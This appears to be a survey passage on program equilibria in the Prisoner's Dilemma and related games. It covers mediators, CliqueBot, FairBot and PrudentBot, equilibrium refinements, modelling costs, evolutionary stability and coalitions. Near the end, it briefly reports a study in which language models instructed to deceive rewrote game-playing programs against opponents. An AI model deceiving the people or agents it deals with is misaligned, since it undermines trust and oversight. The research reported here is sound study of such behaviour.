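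- The stubborn device goes to its own player's home.
- The flexible device goes to the other player's home if the other device is stubborn, and to the third place if it is flexible.

A player who knows the treasure is at home chooses the stubborn device, and otherwise the flexible one, so they always find the treasure. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) extends this to games with private information in general. Conditional commitments can produce feasible payoffs exactly when no player has a reason to misreport what they know and each player, given that knowledge, gets at least what the others can't prevent them from getting.

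Kalai and colleagues leave partial commitments for later work. In a partial commitment, a device might rule out some actions and let the player choose among the rest. Smart contracts work this way in Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach's model, where a contract removes some of its owner's moves from the game.

### Optional mediators

A mediator is a reliable third party that offers to act for the players. Dov Monderer and Tennenholtz introduced the idea in 2006. As *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains, their mediator has a fixed joint strategy for each group of players that might accept its offer. The strategy can depend on messages from the group's members and can correlate their actions. Anyone who declines acts independently.

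Tennenholtz's *Game-Theoretic Recommendations* applies a mediator to the Prisoner's Dilemma. The mediator cooperates for both players if both accept, and defects for a player who accepts alone. Accepting binds a player to whatever the mediator does, but nobody has to accept. With the standard payoffs, the three-by-three table is the same as the one for CooperateBot, DefectBot and CliqueBot, with acceptance in CliqueBot's place. Both players accept and get 3 each, although neither reads the other's program or chooses a matching text.

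The mediator also solves the problem of the team against the Devil, because it can draw one hidden random number for all the players it represents. If all three team members accept, the mediator tosses one coin for them and holds the Devil to 1/2.

Monderer and Tennenholtz mainly look for equilibria that withstand deviations by groups. An equilibrium is strong if no group of players can change their choices together so that every member gains. Mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma isn't strong, since both players gain by switching to cooperation together. The mediated equilibrium is strong because no outcome gives both players more than 3.

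Strong equilibria are harder to find with more players. In the pirate game, a mediator can deter a single defector by hiring lawyers for the other two, so all three accept and get 10 each. But if two pirates decline together, the mediator can hire only one lawyer, and they get 14 each. For symmetric games with n players, Tennenholtz reports that a mediator can achieve the highest total payoff in an equilibrium that withstands groups of up to k players whenever k! divides n. This condition holds for k = 2 with two players but not with three, and for k = 5 with 120 players.

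A mediator can be more powerful if it sees the actions of players who decline to use it. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) lets the mediator's choice depend on those actions. In matching pennies, such a mediator could see the result of a coin toss by a player who declined and hold that player's payoff to 0.

Using this power can hurt the players who accept the mediator. In the paper's example, players reserve restaurants with limited space. A punishing mediator sends everyone who accepted to the outsider's restaurant, so they all suffer from the crowding. The proposed alternative, the Pareto mediator, changes the accepting players' choices only when this makes some of them better off and none of them worse off.

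Such a mediator can sustain cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If both players accept and propose to defect, it switches them both to cooperation. If one declines and defects, it leaves the other player's defection in place. But it can't sustain mutual swerving in Chicken. A driver who declines and goes straight gets 4, because the mediator then makes the other driver swerve to avoid the crash. The mediator meets the credibility requirement but has the same weakness.

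A mediator can have some influence even if players keep control of their choices. Tennenholtz describes one that only promises payments for certain outcomes. In Chicken, it could promise player 1 a payment of 10 if both drive straight, and promise player 2 the same if both swerve. Driving straight is then best for player 1 whatever player 2 does, and swerving is best for player 2 whatever player 1 does. The players get 4 and 1, and the mediator pays nothing. Tennenholtz reports that a mediator can bring about an outcome this way at no cost if and only if it is a Nash equilibrium of the base game. Mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma isn't one, so the mediator would have to pay each player at least 1 to make up for the gain from defecting.

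## Selecting among the equilibria of the program Prisoner's Dilemma

Binding programs and mediators make mutual cooperation possible in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but other equilibria remain. In Tennenholtz's model, the players can get 3 each, 1 each or any equal payoff in between, as well as unequal payoffs such as 2 and 10/3. Nash equilibrium excludes only payoffs below 1. It also doesn't determine the programs' text, since adding the same redundant line to both programs gives another equilibrium. If one player submits CliqueBot and the other FairBot, the programs defect against each other, even though each is part of a cooperative equilibrium.

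Game theorists narrow down equilibria with extra conditions called refinements. Most refinements apply to a pair of strategies, such as the requirement that an equilibrium withstand small mistakes. In program games, researchers also put conditions on individual programs, such as that no opponent can exploit them.

### Weak dominance

One strategy weakly dominates another if it never earns less and sometimes earns more. The program game may have no weakly dominated strategies, so although it seems safe to ignore equilibria that use them, doing so may not rule out any equilibria.

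For any program p, let Fan(p) be the program that cooperates if the opponent's text is exactly p and defects otherwise. Against Fan(p), p earns 3 if it cooperates and 4 if it defects, while every other program earns at most 1. So no program weakly dominates p. This is true even of CooperateBot, which earns 3 against Fan(CooperateBot) while DefectBot earns only 1.

The argument assumes that a program can compare its opponent with a fixed text, that the rules admit Fan(p), and that p halts against it. Tennenholtz's grammar, as printed, fails the first condition because a program can compare the two submitted texts only with each other. Under this grammar, CliqueBot weakly dominates DefectBot. Both earn 1 against DefectBot, but against CliqueBot, CliqueBot earns 3 and DefectBot earns 1. Every other program differs from both, so it responds to both in the same way.

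Weak dominance therefore eliminates the pair of DefectBots in this grammar, but not every form of mutual defection. With `MY_INDEX`, player 1 can submit a text that defects if the two texts differ. If they match, it defects as player 1 and cooperates as player 2. Player 2 can submit a text with the roles reversed. The two texts differ, so both players get 1, and a player who copied the other's text would get 0. Neither text is weakly dominated, because the player who submits it would get 4 if the other player copied it.

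A finite set of programs may not contain Fan(p) either. In the library of eight programs that Duclaux and colleagues study, DupocBot weakly dominates TitForTatBot and CupodBot, and EBot weakly dominates DBot, if the proofs DupocBot needs against DBot and EBot are too long for its budget. DupocBot would no longer weakly dominate TitForTatBot if the library included Fan(TitForTatBot), against which TitForTatBot earns 4 and DupocBot earns 1. DefectBot isn't weakly dominated even in the original library, because the only other programs that earn 4 against CooperateBot are DBot and EBot, and both earn 0 against TitForTatBot.

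A version of the argument works without comparing program texts. Barasz and colleagues show that if two modal agents don't act identically towards all modal agents, some modal agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second. Their example is TrollBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with DefectBot. CooperateBot earns 3 against TrollBot, while FairBot and PrudentBot each earn 1.

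Barasz and colleagues think opponents like TrollBot and Fan(p) are unlikely to arise naturally, and consider PrudentBot good enough against the agents one might expect to meet. But they have no formal definition of "natural", and they find another obstacle to calling any modal agent optimal. Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot_K, a family of delayed FairBots, once K is large enough.

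### Small mistakes

Reinhard Selten proposed in 1975 that an equilibrium should still make sense if players occasionally choose the wrong strategy. Suppose two players get 1 each if both choose A and 0 otherwise. Both choosing B is a Nash equilibrium, because neither player gains by switching alone. But if there is any chance that the other player will choose A by mistake, A is better than B.

*S Equilibrium* (2023) defines a Nash equilibrium as trembling-hand perfect if each player's strategy is also a best reply to every term in some sequence of strategies in which the others choose every option with positive probability and the probability of a mistake shrinks to zero. *Local Distributed Algorithms for Selfish Agents* (2016) points out that such an equilibrium can't include a weakly dominated strategy, because a weakly dominated strategy is never a best reply when every option has positive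 probability. *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (2025) notes that every normal-form game with finitely many strategies has at least one perfect equilibrium.

If the rules admit Fan(p) for every p and all programs halt against each other, every equilibrium in which the players don't randomise over programs passes the test. Suppose player 1 submits p and player 2 means to submit q, but makes a mistake with some small probability. Let three quarters of these mistakes be Fan(p), and spread the rest over all other programs, so that each has some positive probability. The following holds for p and any other program r that player 1 might submit:

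- If player 2 makes no mistake, p earns at least as much as r, because p and q are in equilibrium.
- If player 2 submits Fan(p) by mistake, p earns at least 2 more than r.
- If player 2 makes any other mistake, p earns at most 4 less than r, because all payoffs lie between 0 and 4.

When player 2 makes a mistake, p is therefore ahead on average by at least 3/4 × 2 − 1/4 × 4 = 1/2, so it remains the best reply however rare the mistakes are. Any share of Fan(p) above two thirds is enough. The same argument works for q if most of player 1's mistakes are Fan(q).

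Two DefectBots pass this way only if the most likely mistake is to write a program that cooperates with DefectBot and nothing else. *S Equilibrium* notes more generally that an equilibrium may withstand a very specific set of mistakes but fail against random ones. A strict equilibrium withstands every kind of mistake, as long as mistakes are rare enough, because every deviation lowers the deviating player's payoff by a definite amount.

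A stronger refinement restricts which mistakes are likely. In Roger Myerson's proper equilibrium, from 1978, a mistake that costs a player more is infinitely less likely than one that costs less. This does exclude mutual defection in a finite set of programs that halt against each other and include CliqueBot, if the players don't randomise over programs:

1. In such an equilibrium, both programs defect against every opponent in the set. If player 2's program cooperated with any of them, player 1 would submit that one and get at least 3.
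2. If player 2 mistakenly submits CliqueBot, it defects and the mistake costs nothing. If player 2 mistakenly submits a program that cooperates with player 1's, the mistake costs 1, so it must be far less likely.
3. CliqueBot never earns player 1 less than 1. Player 1's original program earns more than 1 only if player 2 makes a costly mistake.
4. CliqueBot earns 3 when player 2 makes the free mistake of submitting CliqueBot, so player 1 does better to switch.

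FairBot would do as well as CliqueBot in this argument, since it also never earns less than 1 and cooperates with its copy. The set of programs has to be finite because infinitely many mistakes that lower a player's payoff could together be likely even if each is rare. Properness does not solve the rest of the problem, since every strict equilibrium is proper. For example, if a program cooperates with its own copy half the time and always defects against other programs, two copies of it form a strict equilibrium with payoffs of 2 each.

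### Strictness and harmless changes

Two CliqueBots form a strict equilibrium because any other text earns at most 1 against CliqueBot, but two FairBots don't, because CooperateBot also earns 3 against FairBot. This difference matters when writing or running a program lowers its player's payoff. If FairBot's proof search lowers the payoff at all, as it does under Fortnow's discount, CooperateBot is the better reply to FairBot. Two CliqueBots remain an equilibrium even if comparing texts lowers each player's payoff by up to 2.

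Strictness therefore favours CliqueBot, but FairBot is better at cooperating with programs that are written differently. If two players choose at random among four versions of CliqueBot, each has an expected payoff of 1.5. If they choose among DupocBot, CIMCIC, PrudentBot and the ε-grounded FairBot, each gets 3, under the conditions on ε and θ that Oesterheld gives.

The two advantages are incompatible in general. Barasz and colleagues call two agents behaviourally equivalent if Peano Arithmetic proves that they take the same action against every opponent. An agent is behavioural if it takes the same action against equivalent opponents. They prove that all modal agents, including FairBot and PrudentBot, are behavioural. CliqueBot isn't, because it cooperates with exact copies of itself but defects against a reworded copy.

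If player 2 submits a behavioural program, player 1 can add a redundant line to their own program without changing either program's action or their own payoff. So an equilibrium in which one player submits a behavioural program is never strict for the other player. Player 1 would lose by adding the line only if player 2's program punished a change that doesn't affect how player 1's program acts.

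Counting only deviations that change what a program does against some opponent doesn't avoid the conflict, because that opponent may not be in the match. For example, player 1 could replace PrudentBot with a program that acts the same except that it cooperates with one obscure program, other than DefectBot, that always defects. Player 2's PrudentBot checks only how its opponent acts towards PrudentBot and DefectBot, so it still cooperates and player 1 still gets 3. A program that checked more opponents would still leave others unchecked.

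### Costs that restore a mixed equilibrium

Garrabrant's *Prisoners' Dilemma with Costs to Modeling* studies modal agents that pay a cost proportional to how deeply their proof searches are nested. FairBot pays c, and PrudentBot pays 2c because it must also prove that another search fails. CooperateBot and DefectBot pay nothing. With the standard payoffs, the row player earns the following before costs:

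| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| FairBot | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | c |
| PrudentBot | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2c |

The best reply to FairBot is CooperateBot, and the best reply to CooperateBot is DefectBot. If the players don't randomise, mutual defection is the only equilibrium among these four programs. It is now strict, because the other programs either cost more or cooperate with a defector.

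Cooperation is possible again if players choose their programs at random. Suppose each player submits CooperateBot with probability c, PrudentBot with probability c/3 and FairBot otherwise. CooperateBot saves c compared with FairBot because it doesn't search, but it loses 3 whenever it meets PrudentBot, which is c on average. PrudentBot's search lowers its payoff by c more than FairBot's does, but it gains c on average by exploiting CooperateBot. All three programs therefore earn 3 − c. DefectBot earns 1 + 3c, so this is an equilibrium if c is at most 1/2.

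If c is 0.03, for example, each player submits FairBot 96 per cent of the time and expects a payoff of 2.97. The programs fail to cooperate with each other only when CooperateBot meets PrudentBot, which happens in 6 matches out of 10,000. Costs make the pair of FairBots unstable, but they reduce cooperation very little when players can mix their programs in the right proportions. The costs don't explain why players would choose this equilibrium over mutual defection.

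### Finite automata with small costs

Costs can also determine whether an equilibrium exists. *Program equilibria and complexity* (Vartiainen, 2007) models programs as finite automata, which have a fixed number of states and read the opponent's code one symbol at a time. The final state determines the action. A machine costs at least as much as any machine with fewer states.

In this model's version of matching pennies, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets −1. If machines cost nothing, the game has no equilibrium. For any finite list of opposing machines, some larger machine recognises each one and beats it. A player can therefore win almost every time against any random choice of machines, but both players can't do so at once.

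If costs grow without limit as machines get larger, an equilibrium exists. A win is worth only 2 more than a loss, so beyond some size no machine is worth its cost. That leaves finitely many machines, so Nash's theorem applies.

Vartiainen states that as the costs shrink towards zero, both players' equilibrium payoffs in matching pennies approach −1, as if each lost every match. Since the payoffs before costs add up to 0, each player must incur a cost of about 1 by using a larger machine. The slides describe the cost function as bounded, which must be a slip, because the total cost would then also approach zero. The result also depends on machines being unable to toss coins, since a small machine with a private coin would get 0 on average, minus its small cost.

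Small costs have a better effect in a game where both players get 1 if they choose different actions and 0 if they choose the same one. Without programs, the best that two players using the same strategy can do is toss coins, which gives each an expected payoff of 1/2. If they submit constant machines at random, each could gain by switching to a machine that reads the opponent's code and chooses the other action. Vartiainen states that the best payoff in a symmetric equilibrium approaches 1 as costs vanish. This result covers only the best symmetric equilibrium, so it supports only part of the slides' broader conjecture that computers always guarantee coordination.

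These results are hard to carry over to the Prisoner's Dilemma. A machine needs more than n states to recognise one particular text of n symbols and reject all others. All but the very smallest machines have more symbols in their code than they have states, so they cannot be exact CliqueBots. They can check some feature of the opponent's code, but a defector may be able to imitate that feature.

### Evolutionary stability

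The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* recalls that researchers first hoped evolution would solve the problem of choosing among equilibria. The standard test is whether a population that uses one strategy can resist a few mutants. Let Π(S, T) be the payoff of strategy S against strategy T. In the form that Lenaerts (2024) gives, S is evolutionarily stable if every other strategy T satisfies one of two conditions:

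- Π(S, S) > Π(T, S), or
- Π(S, S) = Π(T, S) and Π(S, T) > Π(T, T).

The first condition means that the mutant does worse against existing members of the population than they do against each other. If it does equally well, the second condition requires that it do worse against other mutants than existing members do.

CliqueBot is evolutionarily stable because its equilibrium is strict. A new version of CliqueBot earns 1 against the old population, whose members earn 3 against each other. But the half-cooperating version, which earns 2 against its own copy, is just as stable. A few ordinary CliqueBots can't replace it, because they earn 1 in almost every match. So whichever clique is established first persists, even if it is inefficient.

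DefectBot isn't stable. CliqueBot and DefectBot both earn 1 against DefectBot, but against CliqueBot, CliqueBot earns 3 and DefectBot earns only 1. FairBot isn't stable either. FairBot and CooperateBot each earn 3 against themselves and each other, so neither condition holds.

CooperateBots earn no more than FairBots in a population of FairBots, but their share can grow by chance. If they reach more than two thirds of the population, a DefectBot earns more than 3 on average and starts to spread. Cooperation can still survive, because once DefectBots are present, FairBots earn more than CooperateBots, and more than DefectBots as long as there are more than half as many FairBots as CooperateBots. Cooperation is in much greater danger if FairBots have nearly disappeared by the time DefectBots arrive.

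If using FairBot lowers a player's payoff by c, CooperateBots no longer need luck to spread among FairBots, and FairBots can no longer invade a population of DefectBots from very small numbers. If FairBots' share of the population is f, they earn 1 + 2f − c and DefectBots earn 1, so FairBots spread only if f is above c/2. With c = 0.03, this is 1.5 per cent of the population.

The mixture of CooperateBot, FairBot and PrudentBot is not evolutionarily stable either. Under replicator dynamics, small disturbances slowly grow into wider cycles. CooperateBots spread when PrudentBots are rare, PrudentBots then spread by exploiting them, and FairBots take over again when there are too few CooperateBots left to exploit.

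Duclaux and colleagues compare how well populations of a single program resist invasion by other programs in their library. DefectBot, DBot and EBot can all invade a population of CooperateBots, and OBot can invade a population of TitForTatBots. No program in the library earns more than DupocBot against a population of DupocBots. But selection stops favouring DupocBot over CooperateBot and TitForTatBot once the programs that exploit those two have died out.

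There is less evidence on players who learn to write or adjust programs. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* cites a study in which reinforcement learning agents that could see each other's policies failed to reach cooperative equilibria. In its own experiments, language models rewrote their programs over ten rounds after reading the opponent's previous code. Models instructed to deceive didn't earn substantially more than their opponents. These models played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where a program can also respond to earlier moves, so the result is only weak evidence about selection in the one-shot game.

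### Conditions on single programs

Barasz and colleagues call a program unexploitable if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. DefectBot, CliqueBot, FairBot and PrudentBot are all unexploitable, though for the last two this assumes that the proof system proves only true statements. A player who submits any of them gets at least 1 against every opponent. The ε-grounded FairBot is exploitable, since it cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε and then earns 0.

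If both players insist on unexploitable programs and any random draws are private, only two outcomes remain. Suppose the programs cooperate with probabilities x and y. With probability x(1 − y), player 1 cooperates while player 2 defects, and with probability y(1 − x), the reverse happens. Both probabilities are zero only if both players always cooperate or both always defect. Unexploitability thus excludes unequal splits and partial cooperation, but it doesn't determine which of the two remaining outcomes occurs.

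Whether a program is unexploitable can also depend on which opponents the rules allow. JustBot, another example from Barasz and colleagues, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with FairBot. It acts like FairBot towards every modal agent, so no modal agent can exploit it. But a program that cooperates only with exact copies of FairBot exploits JustBot and gets 4.

Requiring programs to treat others alike if they act alike excludes CliqueBot and every program like it. The requirement assumes that programs can determine how others behave, which no algorithm can do for all programs, so Barasz and colleagues require equal treatment only when there is a proof that the programs are equivalent. The following table compares the conditions when both players submit the same program and using a program carries no payoff penalty.

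| Program | Strict | Evolutionarily stable | Unexploitable | Treats alike programs that act alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DefectBot | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| CliqueBot | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| FairBot | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| PrudentBot | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| ε-grounded FairBot | No | No | No | Yes |

No program could have "yes" in every column, because a program that treats equivalent opponents alike can't punish a harmless rewording.

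### Efficient outcomes and coalitions

Pareto selection keeps an equilibrium only if no other equilibrium is better for one player and at least as good for the other. In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, this rules out mutual defection and the half-cooperating clique. In the equilibria that remain, at least one player always cooperates, and the payoffs range from (11/3, 1) through (3, 3) to (1, 11/3). Selecting mutual cooperation requires a further condition, such as equal payoffs.

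Pareto selection assumes that players expect each other to avoid inefficient equilibria, perhaps because they can talk beforehand. It doesn't determine which program text they should submit. FairBot makes this choice less of a problem in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but Barasz and colleagues point out that it doesn't help in games with several efficient outcomes. Programs modelled on FairBot turn such a game into a coordination or bargaining problem but don't solve it.

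A strong equilibrium must also withstand joint deviations by groups, a condition Monderer and Tennenholtz study with mediators. Two players can jointly switch to any other pair of programs, so an equilibrium is strong only if no outcome would give both players more. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this condition selects the same payoffs as Pareto selection. It assumes that deviators can agree on a joint switch and carry it out.

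The results vary more with three players. In the three-player Prisoner's Dilemma where each cooperator gives everyone 1 and each defector keeps 2, mutual cooperation is a strong equilibrium if all three submit a three-player CliqueBot. If two players deviate together, the third defects, and the two get 4 between them instead of the 6 they get from mutual cooperation, so they can't both gain.

In the pirate game, the even split of 10 each isn't a strong equilibrium, since one lawyer can't stop two pirates who defect together. But all three defecting is a strong equilibrium, because pirates 1 and 2 already get 14, the highest payoff in the game, and pirate 3 gets 0 and can't improve on this alone. Requiring stability against coalitions therefore rules out the even split but allows this unequal outcome, which also wastes two of the 30 gold pieces.

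There may also be no strong equilibrium. Barasz and colleagues mention three players who must divide a prize and lose it unless a majority agrees on a split. If the prize is 30, two of the players always get 20 or less between them. Those two can agree to split the whole prize so that both get more. So whatever programs the players submit, two of them can gain by replacing theirs.
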